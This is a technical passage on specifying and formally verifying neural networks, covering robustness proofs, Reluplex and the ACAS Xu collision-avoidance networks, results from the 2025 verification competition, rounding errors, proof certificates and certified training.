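Rushby proposed separating the requirements that developers could make precise from those they could not. Service requirements cover things like input and output formats, speed and the ability to explain an answer. Developers can state these as exactly as for any other software. Competency requirements concern knowledge or human skill, such as diagnosing a machine's faults as well as the factory's experts do, and Rushby accepted that these might have to remain vague.

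His minimum requirements are the part of competency that developers can sometimes make precise. For example, SRI's AALPS program planned how to load army equipment onto transport aircraft. Nobody could easily define the best loading plan, let alone check that a given plan was the best. But the aircraft had to stay balanced within certain limits while a crew moved heavy equipment inside it and dropped the equipment by parachute. A separate program could check any plan against this requirement by calculating the centre of gravity at every stage of the unloading.

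A stop-sign detector can have service requirements of this kind, such as accepting pictures of a certain size and returning a label within 50 milliseconds. A minimum competency requirement such as "never miss a stop sign within 30 metres" is harder to specify, even though it sounds as definite as the limits on the aircraft's balance. The centre of gravity can be calculated from the weights and positions of the cargo, which a loading program has to handle anyway, but a picture contains no number that indicates whether a stop sign is present. Rushby's minimum requirements are therefore most useful where the forbidden outcome can be calculated from quantities the system already has.

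Seshia and colleagues suggest starting instead with the behaviour of the whole vehicle. One can require a car to keep a minimum distance from other objects, which is a statement about physical quantities, and then work out what the network that interprets the camera images must do to meet that requirement. They also note that a hand-programmed perception module would be just as hard to specify. The difficulty comes from the task, and learning lets engineers build a system without first working out how to specify the task.

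Rushby thought that in a field like medical diagnosis, the standard for a system's performance almost certainly had to come from comparison with human experts. In one evaluation of MYCIN, a panel of experts judged 65 percent of the program's recommendations to be correct. None of the nine people scored in the same evaluation, who ranged from students to faculty members, did better than 62.5 percent.

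Berry recommends a similar comparison for stop signs. He measures recall, the percentage of stop-sign pictures that the detector finds, and precision, the percentage of its detections that are correct. In his example, 200 of 1,000 pictures contain a stop sign. The detector selects 400 pictures, of which 190 contain one, so its recall is 95 percent and its precision 47.5 percent. That may be acceptable if people will check the selected pictures to build a training set, since they have 400 to check rather than 1,000. A car using this detector would often stop for no reason, and drivers behind it might not react in time. Berry therefore makes the intended use part of the requirement, and suggests that the detector in the car should do at least as well as people do. Engineers can estimate whether it does by testing it on a sample of pictures, but they cannot prove it for every picture the car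 might encounter.

### "Never give a harmful answer"

The circularity argument also applies to language models, whose inputs and outputs are both text. Developers might want to prove that a model never gives a harmful answer, but they would first need a formula that defines "harmful answer". A formula that was true of exactly the harmful answers would be a perfect filter, which nobody has.

Harm is in one way even harder to define than a stop sign, because it can depend on facts outside the text. A nurse and a suicidal person might both ask what dose of a painkiller is fatal and receive the same answer, which is useful to the nurse but dangerous for the suicidal person. No formula that refers only to the question and answer could classify both exchanges correctly. People also disagree about what counts as harmful, so a collection of labelled answers partly reflects who labelled them.

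Some narrower requirements are easy to state, such as that an answer must not contain a particular password or must follow a certain format, and an ordinary program can check each answer for them. A list of forbidden words is just as precise, but it could block the nurse's question while missing a harmful answer phrased differently. In *The CAISAR Platform*, which presents a tool for specifying and verifying learned models, Alberti, Bobot and colleagues (2025) conclude that specifying the intended function of models that work on images or text is often impractical, if not impossible.

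### Requirements without human concepts

Much of the research on verifying networks therefore uses properties that one can write directly in terms of a network's numbers. Alberti and colleagues give the general form that VNN-LIB, the language used in the field's annual competition, can express. Leaving aside comparisons between outputs, which the language also allows, it is:

if aᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ bᵢ for every input i, then cⱼ ≤ yⱼ ≤ dⱼ for every output j.

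Here a and b are lower and upper limits on the inputs, and c and d are limits on the outputs. This form is useful for requirements when each number measures something people care about. For example, engineers wrote nine properties for the aircraft collision-avoidance networks. Similarly, one can require a network that controls a boiler to set the heating power to zero whenever the water temperature is between 95 and 110 degrees. This requirement needs no labelled examples, because the input is a thermometer reading, whose meaning is known before training begins.

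For images, the most common choice is local robustness. Given a network f, an input x and a distance ε, the requirement is:

for every x′, if ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε, then f(x′) = f(x).

Here f(x) is the label the network gives to x, and ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the two inputs, often measured as the largest change to any single value. If pixel values run from 0 to 255 and ε is 2, the requirement covers every picture in which no value differs from the original by more than 2. Each value then has five possibilities, or fewer if it is close to 0 or 255, so there are up to about 10^105,214 such pictures. Nobody could test them all, but the formula defines them in one line without referring to dogs or stop signs. A person only has to choose x and ε and judge that changes of this size should not affect the label.

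The requirement has to be local. If it held around every possible picture, the network would have to give them all the same label, because a series of changes, each no larger than ε, can turn any picture into any other. The requirement can be impossible to meet even around just two pictures. If the network labels one "dog" and the other "cat", and they are no more than 2ε apart, then a picture halfway between them is within ε of both and would need both labels.

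Researchers therefore have to choose which inputs the requirement covers. Ideally, it would cover the pictures the network will receive in use and exclude noise. Xie and colleagues note that when a requirement covers all inputs, the counterexamples are often unlike anything the network was meant to handle, and so of little value. But Cordeiro and colleagues point out that the inputs a network will receive usually have no precise mathematical definition. Researchers usually use a small region around each training example instead, and apply the example's label to the whole region. But if a dog in a training photograph is photographed again from one step to the left, the new picture will normally lie outside all of these regions.

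## How a proof about a trained network is computed and what it costs

Once somebody has written a requirement in terms of a network's numbers, a program can try to prove it. In the proof about Bollig's second network, only one ReLU unit could switch between passing on its sum and returning zero, which left two cases. Verifiers for larger networks work in much the same way, by finding which units can switch and then going through the cases.

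### Two units by hand

Consider the network

y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁),

where both inputs lie between 0 and 1. The claim to prove is that y never exceeds 1.5. A person may notice that the formula gives the distance between the two inputs, which is at most 1, but a verifier has to get there by calculation.

Bound propagation requires the least computation. It calculates guaranteed lower and upper limits on every value in the network, layer by layer. Since x₁ and x₂ lie between 0 and 1, x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1. Both ReLUs therefore output values between 0 and 1. Their sum lies between 0 and 2, which is not enough to prove the claim.

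The limit of 2 is correct but loose. To reach it, both units would have to output 1 at once, but the first does so only when x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, and the second only when x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1. Interval limits keep only two numbers for each unit, so they don't capture that both units depend on the same inputs. The looseness also accumulates in a deeper network. If the next layer multiplied y by 3, the excess of 1 would become 3.

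Branch and bound deals with this by splitting the problem into cases and bounding each one. If x₁ is at least x₂, the second unit outputs 0 and the first outputs x₁ − x₂, so y is at most 1. If x₁ is less than x₂, the units swap roles and y is again at most 1. These two cases cover every pair of inputs, which proves the claim.

A verifier can also split the input ranges. Cutting both ranges at 0.5 gives four squares, and interval limits show that y is at most 1 in each. This works well for two inputs, but for a picture with 150,528 values, cutting every range in half would give 2^150,528 boxes.

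Better limits can make splitting unnecessary. When z lies between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) never exceeds (z + 1)/2, the straight line that meets it at both ends of the range. Applying this to both units gives

y ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 + (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2 = 1.

The inputs cancel because the limits are now formulas in x₁ and x₂ instead of fixed numbers. This method, called linear bound propagation, proves the original claim in one step, but it can still be too loose to prove other claims, such as that y is never more than x₁ + x₂. When both inputs are 0, that claim requires y to be 0, but the straight lines show only that y is at most 1. Splitting the problem into two cases proves the claim. If x₁ is at least x₂, then y = x₁ − x₂, which cannot exceed x₁ + x₂ because x₂ is not negative. The other case is the same with the inputs exchanged.

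Most current verifiers alternate between computing limits and splitting. If the limits don't prove the claim, the verifier splits on a unit whose sign is still undecided and computes the limits again.

### Asking a solver for a counterexample

One can also give the whole problem to a general-purpose solver and ask it for an input that breaks the claim. For the example, the solver looks for numbers that satisfy all of these conditions:

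- x₁ and x₂ lie between 0 and 1, z₁ = x₁ − x₂, and z₂ = x₂ − x₁;
- either z₁ ≥ 0 and r₁ = z₁, or z₁ ≤ 0 and r₁ = 0;
- either z₂ ≥ 0 and r₂ = z₂, or z₂ ≤ 0 and r₂ = 0;
- r₁ + r₂ > 1.5.

If no such numbers exist, the claim is true. Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers accept conditions in this form. They choose one alternative from each "either … or" and check whether the remaining linear conditions have a solution.

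Mixed-integer programming replaces each "either … or" with a variable b that must be 0 or 1. For a unit whose sum z lies between −1 and 1, the conditions are:

r ≥ 0, r ≥ z, r ≤ b, r ≤ z + 1 − b.

Setting b to 1 forces r to equal z, and setting b to 0 forces r to be 0 and z to be at most 0, so the two settings together describe the ReLU exactly.

Solvers for such problems usually begin by letting b take any value between 0 and 1. The largest r these conditions then allow is (z + 1)/2, the same straight line as before. If that is too loose, the solver tries b = 0 and b = 1 separately, the same split as before. Wider limits on z loosen the first estimate here too. If z were known only to lie between −1,000 and 1,000, the conditions would need 1,000 in place of 1, and the first estimate would allow r to be about 500.

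### Two to the power n

A network with n undecided ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ combinations of cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 units. Many combinations are usually impossible. In the example, the two units can never both be positive, which halves the work. But a verifier has to determine which combinations are impossible, and in the worst case it may have to check exponentially many of them.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved that the problem is NP-complete, by showing that a network can represent a classic logic puzzle. The puzzle, 3-SAT, consists of a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and asks whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause true. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, a small piece of network computes that clause as

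1 − max(0, 1 − (a + b + (1 − c))).

The result is 1 if the clause is true and 0 if it is false. A final unit adds up the results for all m clauses, and the sum is m only if every clause is true. Extra units rule out inputs that are not close to 0 or 1. A verifier that could quickly decide whether the sum can reach m would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly. Nobody knows an algorithm that quickly solves every 3-SAT puzzle, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

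Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it once, but proving that none exists may require working through an enormous number of cases.

### Reluplex and the collision-avoidance networks

Katz and colleagues wanted to verify the neural networks in ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system had relied on a table that listed the right advice for each combination of sensor measurements. The table took up more than 2 gigabytes, which was a concern for certified aircraft hardware, so engineers trained 45 small networks to replace it. Together, the networks needed less than 3 megabytes. The system chooses a network based on its previous advice and on how soon the two aircraft will lose vertical separation.

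Each network has 300 ReLUs in six layers and five inputs:

- ρ, the distance to the other aircraft, in feet;
- θ, the direction of the other aircraft, measured from straight ahead, in radians;
- ψ, the heading of the other aircraft relative to one's own, in radians;
- v_own and v_int, the speeds of the two aircraft, in feet per second.

The five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak and strong turns to the left and right. The system gives the advice with the lowest score.

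Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties. The third concerns an aircraft that is straight ahead and approaching:

if 1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980 and v_int ≥ 960, then "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score.

An angle of 0.06 radians is about 3.4 degrees, and a relative heading of 3.10 radians means the aircraft have almost exactly opposite headings. At these speeds they would cover the distance between them in less than a second. The limits are precise, and someone who knows about aircraft could dispute any of them without looking at the network's weights.

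Reluplex, the verifier the group built for this, extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for solving linear inequalities. It treats the values before and after each ReLU as separate variables and temporarily lets them violate the ReLU rule. To find inputs for which y is at least 0.5 in the two-unit network, it can start with every value at zero and raise y to 0.5. The units' outputs must add up to y, so it raises r₁ to 0.5 as well. It then raises z₁ to 0.5 to match r₁. Because z₁ is x₁ − x₂, it also raises x₁ to 0.5, which lowers z₂ to −0.5. All the conditions now hold, and it has found the input (0.5, 0) without splitting either unit into cases. Reluplex splits a unit into its two cases only after repairing that unit five times.

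This delay made a large difference. The group gave Reluplex and five general-purpose solvers eight simple queries about two of the networks, with a limit of four hours per query. Reluplex answered all eight, in 2 to 93 seconds each. The best of the others, the commercial solver Gurobi, answered three. It solved those three quickly, without case splits, and ran out of time on the five that needed them.

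The third property held for all 42 networks tested. The proofs took just under eight hours, or about 11 minutes per network. The first property was harder to prove. It limits the score for "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Reluplex proved it for 41 networks in about four and a half days of computing and ran out of time on the other four. Reluplex also failed to settle the seventh property, which covers nearly the whole range of inputs and forbids strong turns when the vertical separation is large.

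Proof time depended heavily on the size of the input region a claim covered. For one of the networks, Katz and colleagues also tried to prove local robustness around chosen inputs. At one input, the proof took 6 seconds for a distance of 0.01 and about four hours for a distance of 0.1.

Some of the properties were false, and the named inputs helped the engineers decide what to do. The second property requires that "clear of conflict" never have the worst score when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. It failed for 35 of 36 networks. The engineers judged this acceptable because the networks are strongly biased toward repeating their previous advice, and concluded that the requirement was too strict. A counterexample to the eighth property confirmed a disagreement with the original table that had already appeared in simulations, and the engineers planned to retrain that network.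 If the inputs had been pixel values instead of distances and speeds, the engineers could not have told in this way whether the network or the requirement was wrong.

The proofs concern only the advice and do not establish that an aircraft that follows it will avoid a collision. Katz and colleagues suggested combining their method with earlier work that had identified safe regions for a related collision-avoidance system.

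### What the 2025 competition showed

In 2025 three verifiers settled all 186 questions about the ten ACAS Xu properties, including those Reluplex had failed to settle, with a limit of 116 seconds per question (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). This contest, held annually since 2020, is the best record of what verifiers can do. The next results were due in July 2026 (Wooding, 2026, *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation*).

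Each question in the contest gives the verifier a network, a property and a time limit within which to prove the property or find a counterexample. In 2025, a right answer earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 150. If two tools disagreed, the one that reported a violation had to supply an input, which the organisers ran through the network. All tools ran on rented computers that cost the same, and a whole set of questions could take no more than six hours.

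Seven tools completed the contest. α,β-CROWN won with 1,566.9 of a possible 1,600 points in the main track, followed by NeuralSAT with 1,430.2 and PyRAT with 1,228.4. α,β-CROWN combines linear bound propagation with branch and bound and runs on graphics processors, which can handle many cases at the same time. The α in its name refers to a way of tightening the limits. When a ReLU's input z can have either sign, any line αz with α between 0 and 1 stays under the ReLU, and the program searches for the values of α that give the best result. The β refers to a method for using the condition that defines each case, such as z ≥ 0, when computing that case's limits. Kaulen and colleagues observe that the best tools are converging on this general design.

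In the main track, α,β-CROWN solved 2,575 of 2,699 questions, or about 95 percent. That figure flatters the field, because 1,080 of the questions concerned two tiny networks for classifying sentences. The results for individual sets are more informative:

| Task | Parameters | Inputs | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classification (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
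| Image classification with small transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 125 of 200 |
| Image classification (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 129 of 200 |
| Image classification (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 175 of 200 |
| Image classification (VGG16) | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |

These shares depend on who chose the questions. The α,β-CROWN team proposed the transformer, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet sets and left out the easier pictures, which a basic version of its method could already verify, so the tool would do better on pictures chosen at random. But the people who propose questions also have reason to pick networks and properties that at least some tool can handle within the time limit.

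### Is checking rules any easier?

An exponential worst case does not by itself show that proofs about networks are impractical. The number of combinations KB-Reducer had to consider when checking a rule base could also grow exponentially, yet rule-base checkers were useful.

The objection is fair, but rule bases avoid the worst case because, as Ginsberg argued, somebody has to write every distinction. A network can make a huge number of distinctions with very few weights. Take the function

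g(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 0.5).

As x goes from 0 to 1, g rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. Feeding the result into a second copy of g produces two peaks, and each further copy doubles the number. Fifty copies contain 100 ReLUs, but the function they compute has 2⁵⁰ straight pieces, about 10¹⁵. A rule base would need a separate rule for each piece, which is more than anyone could write.

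Ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything so extreme, and trained networks often avoid the worst case. Katz and colleagues found that after Reluplex had split about 10 percent of the ReLUs in an ACAS Xu network, the limits often decided all the others. The first property still took an average of 37,000 splits per network, but that is far fewer than 2³⁰⁰.

Even networks that encode logic puzzles are not always hard to verify. The 2025 contest included 100 of them, with up to 100 variables each, and three tools solved them all. NP-completeness means that some instances will be too hard for any known method, but it doesn't identify which ones.

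There is no assurance that a particular trained network will be easy to verify. Two networks can behave identically while one is much harder to check than the other. A program called ReluSplitter, for example, rewrites a network so that it gives exactly the same outputs but has more units whose sign is undecided. The contest included both the rewritten networks and the originals, and α,β-CROWN solved 78 percent of those questions.

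Engineers can make verification easier by planning for it. Some training methods compute limits on the network's outputs during training and reward the network for keeping them tight. One set of questions in the contest compared networks trained this way with ordinary ones. Such methods impose a little of the discipline that an author imposes on a rule base, but they have to be applied before or during training, and they restrict what the network can learn.

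### The distance to a language model

The largest network in the contest, VGG16, had 138 million parameters. OpenAI's 2020 language model GPT-3 has 175 billion, nearly 1,300 times as many, and some later models are larger.

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. α,β-CROWN settled all 18 questions about VGG16 but only 125 of 200 about transformers with less than a thousandth as many parameters. Some of the VGG16 questions allowed only a single pixel to change. When the inputs can vary only slightly, most ReLUs stay either on or off, so the network is close to linear in that region. Having few inputs also makes verification easier. Three tools solved all 21 questions about a set of image-generating networks in which only five input numbers could vary, although the networks had up to 68 million parameters and some had transformer parts.

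Transformers, the design behind current language models, pose an additional difficulty because their attention layers use exponentials and multiply together numbers that both depend on the input. Splitting a ReLU into two cases makes it exactly linear in each, but no finite number of cases makes a product linear. For example, when x is between 0 and 1, the true maximum of x(1 − x) is 0.25, but interval limits treat the two factors as independent and give a maximum of 1. Cutting the range in half lowers this limit to 0.5. Further cuts bring it arbitrarily close to 0.25, but no finite number of cuts reaches it.

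The image-classifying transformers in the contest were also much simpler than real ones. They had two or three layers with three attention heads each, and their designers had replaced layer normalization, a standard component, because it is hard to verify. They classified about 60 percent of ordinary test pictures correctly. Each verification task was to determine whether changing each pixel value by at most 1/255 of its range could change the label.

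A language model also generates its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each new token becomes part of the next input, so an answer of 500 tokens takes 500 passes through the network. A proof about the whole answer would have to cover all of these passes and every continuation the model might produce.

The sentence-classification questions show how researchers currently get around this. They concern chatbot safety, such as recognizing when a user asks whether they are talking to a human. A separate language model, Sentence-BERT, turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a classifier with 128 ReLUs takes 30 numbers as its input. The proof covers the classifier but not the language model that supplies its input.

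Even a verifier that could handle 175 billion parameters could not by itself prove that a network never produces harmful answers, because nobody has a formula that defines a "harmful answer".

### When the arithmetic is not exact

The calculations so far ignore rounding in the deployed network. Szász and colleagues showed that this rounding can make a proven limit fail. In the common single-precision format, the representable numbers near 100 million are 8 apart. Suppose a program adds 100,000,000, x and −100,000,000 in that order, with x between 0 and 1. The exact answer is x, but the program rounds the first sum to 100,000,000 and so returns 0.

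One can prove over the real numbers that the result is at least 0.5 whenever x is at least 0.5, but the program will violate this every time. If it adds the two large numbers first, it gets the right answer. Different processors can add numbers in different orders, so the same network can satisfy a property on one machine and violate it on another.

The 2025 contest ran into this difficulty with its own networks. When the organisers replayed some verifiers' counterexamples on different hardware, rounding errors could change the outputs enough for the violation to disappear. They had not encountered this in earlier years. They published two sets of results, one that required an exact violation and another that accepted inputs within a millionth of one, and two tools swapped places between the rankings.

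Those cases involved doubtful counterexamples, but rounding can undermine proofs too. *TORCHLEAN* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Jia and Rinard (2020) that exploited numerical error to refute claims that networks were robust. The risk is greatest when the bound a proof establishes is close to the limit in the claim. The two-unit network's output stays at or below 1 and the claim allows 1.5, so ordinary rounding would not make up the difference. A verifier can also include possible rounding errors in its bounds, as PyRAT's developers say their tool does.

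Verifiers also use rounded arithmetic. Reluplex did so because exact fractions would have made it at least ten times slower. It measured its accumulated error every 5,000 steps and recalculated when the error grew too large, but Katz and colleagues acknowledged that this did not guarantee soundness. Their results about ACAS Xu are therefore strong evidence, but not quite mathematical proofs.

Programming mistakes can also make a verifier's proofs wrong. One set in the 2025 contest consisted of 50 false properties whose counterexamples are hard to find. NeuralSAT reported 12 of them as proved, and CORA, another verifier, reported 18. The α,β-CROWN team designed this set and its own tool found all 50 counterexamples, so the comparison between tools may not be quite fair, but a proof of a false property is an error regardless of who designed the test. In the CIFAR-100 set, a tool called NNV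 reported 190 of 200 properties as proved, although α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 29 of the 200. At least 19 of NNV's results must therefore have been wrong, possibly because one of its methods gives only probabilistic guarantees.

### Checking the proof separately

One remedy is for the verifier to write down its proof, so that a much simpler program can check it. For the two-unit network, this proof certificate would record the split into x₁ ≥ x₂ and x₁ ≤ x₂ and list the inequalities that together show y is at most 1 in each case. The checker would only have to confirm that the two cases cover every possible input and that the inequalities prove the bound in each case, regardless of how the verifier found them.

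Certificates can become very large because they have to record every case, and the number of cases can grow exponentially with the number of units. Elboher, Isac and colleagues write in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) that verifiers also have to switch off some of their time-saving methods when they produce certificates, because no one has worked out how to record the steps those methods take.

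Elboher and colleagues propose a way to shorten the certificate by proving the property for a smaller network. Suppose a unit's output always lies between 0.9 and 1, and the next layer multiplies it by 2. Their method can remove the unit and add "some number between 1.8 and 2" to the next layer's sum instead. The smaller network can then produce every output the original can, and possibly others. If none of these outputs violates the property, the original network satisfies it too. The certificate has one part for the smaller network and another showing that the replacement was valid. If the smaller network allows a violation that the original does not, the program adds detail to the smaller network and tries again. Elboher and colleagues describe the work as preliminary and leave measuring the space it saves to future experiments.

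A certificate protects against mistakes in the verifier, but the proof it confirms may apply to a different network from the one in use. Engineers usually build a network in one program, convert it to another format for verification and run it with a third piece of software. George and colleagues point out that the conversion can change details such as how the network treats the edge of a picture.

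TorchLean tries to keep a network's definition, execution and verification in one place. The engineer defines the network inside Lean, a programming language in which a small trusted program checks every proof. The same definition can be interpreted over exact real numbers for a proof, over rounded numbers for running the network, or over intervals for bound propagation. Outside verifiers such as α,β-CROWN can still search for a proof, but Lean checks their certificates against that definition. TorchLean also has a formal model of single-precision arithmetic, so theorems can account for rounding.

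This protection does not cover the code that runs on graphics processors. TorchLean can call such code for speed, but George and colleagues treat it as an unverified external component. Anyone who relies on the proof must still trust that the processor carries out the calculation the definition describes.

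## What a robustness proof covers

Suppose a verifier has proved local robustness for one photograph of a stop sign, which the network labels "stop sign". The proof shows that the label stays the same as long as no pixel value changes by more than 2 on the scale from 0 to 255. This covers an enormous number of pictures, but to a person they all look like the same photograph.

### One certificate for one picture

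Researchers call such a guarantee a certificate. This one covers faint sensor noise and deliberate tampering, as long as both stay within the limit of 2. A second photograph of the same sign almost certainly exceeds that limit. Where the red of the sign meets the white of the lettering, the green value might jump from 30 to 240 between neighbouring pixels. Shifting the picture sideways by one pixel then changes some values by 210, about a hundred times the limit. A slight rotation has the same effect along every edge, and rain or a different sign would usually change much more. The network may label all these pictures correctly, but the certificate does not guarantee it.

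The network's label for the original picture may also be wrong. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on networks designed for certification, stresses that a certificate shows a prediction to be stable, not correct. If the network mistakes a speed-limit sign for a stop sign, a certificate guarantees that it will make the same mistake on every picture within the certified range. To certify correctness, the system would need access to the right answer while in use, and Brau and colleagues think no current approach comes close to providing that.

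### Certified accuracy

Researchers combine the proofs with an ordinary test to get a single figure for a whole network, called certified accuracy. It is the share of test pictures that the network labels correctly and that also have a certificate of a stated size. Suppose a network labels 80 of 100 test pictures correctly, and a verifier proves robustness for 70 of the 100, including 5 that the network labels wrongly. The certified accuracy is 65 percent. A network that answered "dog" to everything would be perfectly robust, but if a tenth of the test pictures showed dogs, its certified accuracy would be 10 percent.

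Certified accuracy depends on mathematical proofs, but also on the labels people gave the test pictures, which determine whether an answer counts as correct. It is therefore an estimate, like any other test result, and applies to new pictures only if they resemble the ones in the test.

The figure also means little without the size of the allowed change and the way of measuring it. Some researchers limit the largest change to any single value, and others limit the Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Both groups usually scale pixel values from 0 to 1, so one brightness level is 1/255. A Euclidean distance of 1 allows one value to change from its minimum to its maximum, or all 150,528 values in a 224 by 224 color picture to change by about two-thirds of a level each.

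### Training a network so that proofs succeed

A network can withstand strong attacks even when a verifier fails to prove it robust. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) trained a network adversarially, that is, on pictures altered to mislead it. The network classified pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs in ten classes. It still labelled 72.4 percent of the test pictures correctly when AutoAttack, a strong attack program, could change each pixel value by up to 2/255. But when Melis and colleagues tried to verify the first ten pictures with α,β-CROWN, allowing 1,000 seconds for each, they obtained no proofs. Its certified accuracy was therefore roughly zero, although the network may be quite robust.

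Certified training makes such proofs easier by including bound propagation in training. Suppose a training picture shows a dog, and the network's scores are 4 for "dog" and 2.5 for "cat". The training program computes interval limits on both scores over all the allowed changes to the picture, and gets 2 to 6 for "dog" and 1 to 4 for "cat". It then takes the worst combination, 2 for "dog" and 4 for "cat", and calculates the training error as if the network had produced those scores. Adjusting the weights to reduce this error raises the lower limit for "dog" and lowers the upper limit for "cat". Once the lower limit for "dog" is above the upper limit for every other class, the limits prove that no allowed change to the picture can change the label.

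However, certified training penalises any arrangement with loose interval limits, such as the earlier two-unit network, even when that arrangement would help the network classify pictures. Melis and colleagues report that training with tighter limits consistently gives worse results, although one might expect it to reduce this problem. One explanation they cite is that tighter limits make the training error change abruptly as the weights change, which makes the error harder to reduce.

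The best recent methods therefore mix the two kinds of training:

total error = (1 − α) · (error on attacked pictures) + α · (error from interval limits).

In Melis and colleagues' method, AD-CERT, the first part rewards a new network for matching its "teacher", the adversarially trained network. When they lowered α in one set of experiments, ordinary accuracy rose. Certified accuracy also rose at first, then fell sharply.

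The new network for changes of up to 2/255 had a certified accuracy of 65.1 percent, but its ordinary accuracy, on unaltered pictures, was 79.2 percent, compared with 88.7 percent for its teacher. For changes of up to 8/255, the new network had a certified accuracy of 35.8 percent and an ordinary accuracy of 53.7 percent, compared with 73.6 percent for its teacher. Training for robustness seems to have already lowered the teachers' ordinary accuracy, since the one trained against larger changes scored much lower.

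### Limiting how fast the scores can change

Designers can also build the guarantee into the network. A network has Lipschitz constant L if changing the input by some distance never changes the output by more than L times that distance. If the highest score exceeds the next highest by M, the label cannot change within a Euclidean distance of

M / (√2 · L).

For example, with L = 1 and scores of 3 and 2, the label cannot change within a distance of about 0.71. The calculation takes one run of the network and no case splits, so a system can compute a certificate for every photograph it receives.

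Multiplying the layers' constants gives a valid L for the whole network. In an ordinary network, the product is usually so large that the certificates are useless. Designers therefore use layers with a constant of 1, often by restricting the weights to matrices that rotate or reflect a list of numbers without stretching it. They must also train the network to keep the correct score well ahead of the others, because when M is tiny, the certificate covers only tiny changes to the input.

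In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) built networks of this kind with up to 2 billion parameters, far more than any network in the 2025 verification contest. So size alone doesn't prevent certification if the designers plan for it from the start. Transformers are harder to certify because standard attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant. Researchers have designed substitutes for these layers, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates comparable in size to those of convolutional networks, the older standard design for images.

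### Voting over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing works with any classifier, including one too large or complicated to verify. It proceeds in four steps:

1. Make many copies of the picture and add random noise to every value in each copy, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ.
2. Run the classifier f on all the copies.
3. Return the label that comes up most often.
4. Use the size of the majority to calculate a distance within which the winning label cannot change.

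*Dual Randomized Smoothing* defines the new classifier g by the formula

g(x) = the label c for which the probability that f(x + noise) = c is highest.

Suppose f answers "dog" on one side of a flat boundary and "cat" on the other. If "dog" wins 84 percent of the votes, the picture lies σ from the boundary, because 84 percent of a bell curve lies below one standard deviation above its centre. Moving the picture σ towards the boundary would tie the vote. One can prove that no other arrangement of labels with the same 84 percent lets a shorter move tie it. The guaranteed distance is therefore σ for a majority of 84 percent and 2σ for 97.7 percent. The general formula is σ·Φ⁻¹(p), where p is the winning label's probability and Φ⁻¹ converts a share of the bell curve into a number of standard deviations.

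The program can only estimate p, because it can run only a finite number of copies. If the network labels all 1,000 copies "dog", one can be 99.9 percent confident only that p is at least 99.3 percent, which gives a distance of about 2.5σ. If it labels all of 100,000 copies "dog", the distance rises to about 3.8σ, but this takes a hundred times as much computation. In either case, random sampling can produce a false certificate, with a probability of up to one in a thousand for each picture.

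The guarantee also applies only to g, the classifier that takes the vote. The original f's output may still change when a single pixel changes slightly, so an engineer who certifies g and then installs f to save time has no guarantee.

Smoothing also lowers accuracy, because f has to classify very noisy pictures. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) describes the common remedy of cleaning each copy with a diffusion model, a type of network that generates images by removing noise. Large distances require strong noise, and *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) reports that the diffusion model can then estimate the noise wrongly, which makes the classifier less accurate.

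### The best figures

The table lists some of the best results published by 2026 for guarantees that do not depend on random sampling. The AD-CERT and SortNet figures come from the comparison by Melis and colleagues, and the LipNeXt figures come from Hu and colleagues.

| Pictures | Allowed change | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 per value | AD-CERT | 79.2% | 65.1% |
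| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per value | SortNet | 54.8% | 40.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Euclidean distance 36/255 | LipNeXt | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Euclidean distance 108/255 | LipNeXt | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| ImageNet | Euclidean distance 36/255 | LipNeXt | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | Euclidean distance 1 | LipNeXt | 41.0% | 22.4% |

SortNet, like LipNeXt, has a built-in Lipschitz constant of 1. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) describes Lipschitz-based methods as the undisputed leaders on CIFAR-10 for changes of 8/255.

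The 81.7 and 65.1 percent figures aren't directly comparable because they allow different amounts of change to a picture. A Euclidean distance of 36/255, spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture, changes each value by about 0.65 of a level, while AD-CERT's certificates allow every value to change by 2 levels at once. LipNeXt's CIFAR-10 results also relied on extra training pictures from a diffusion model. Without them, Hu and colleagues' best network at 36/255 had an ordinary accuracy of 85.0 percent and a certified accuracy of 73.2 percent.

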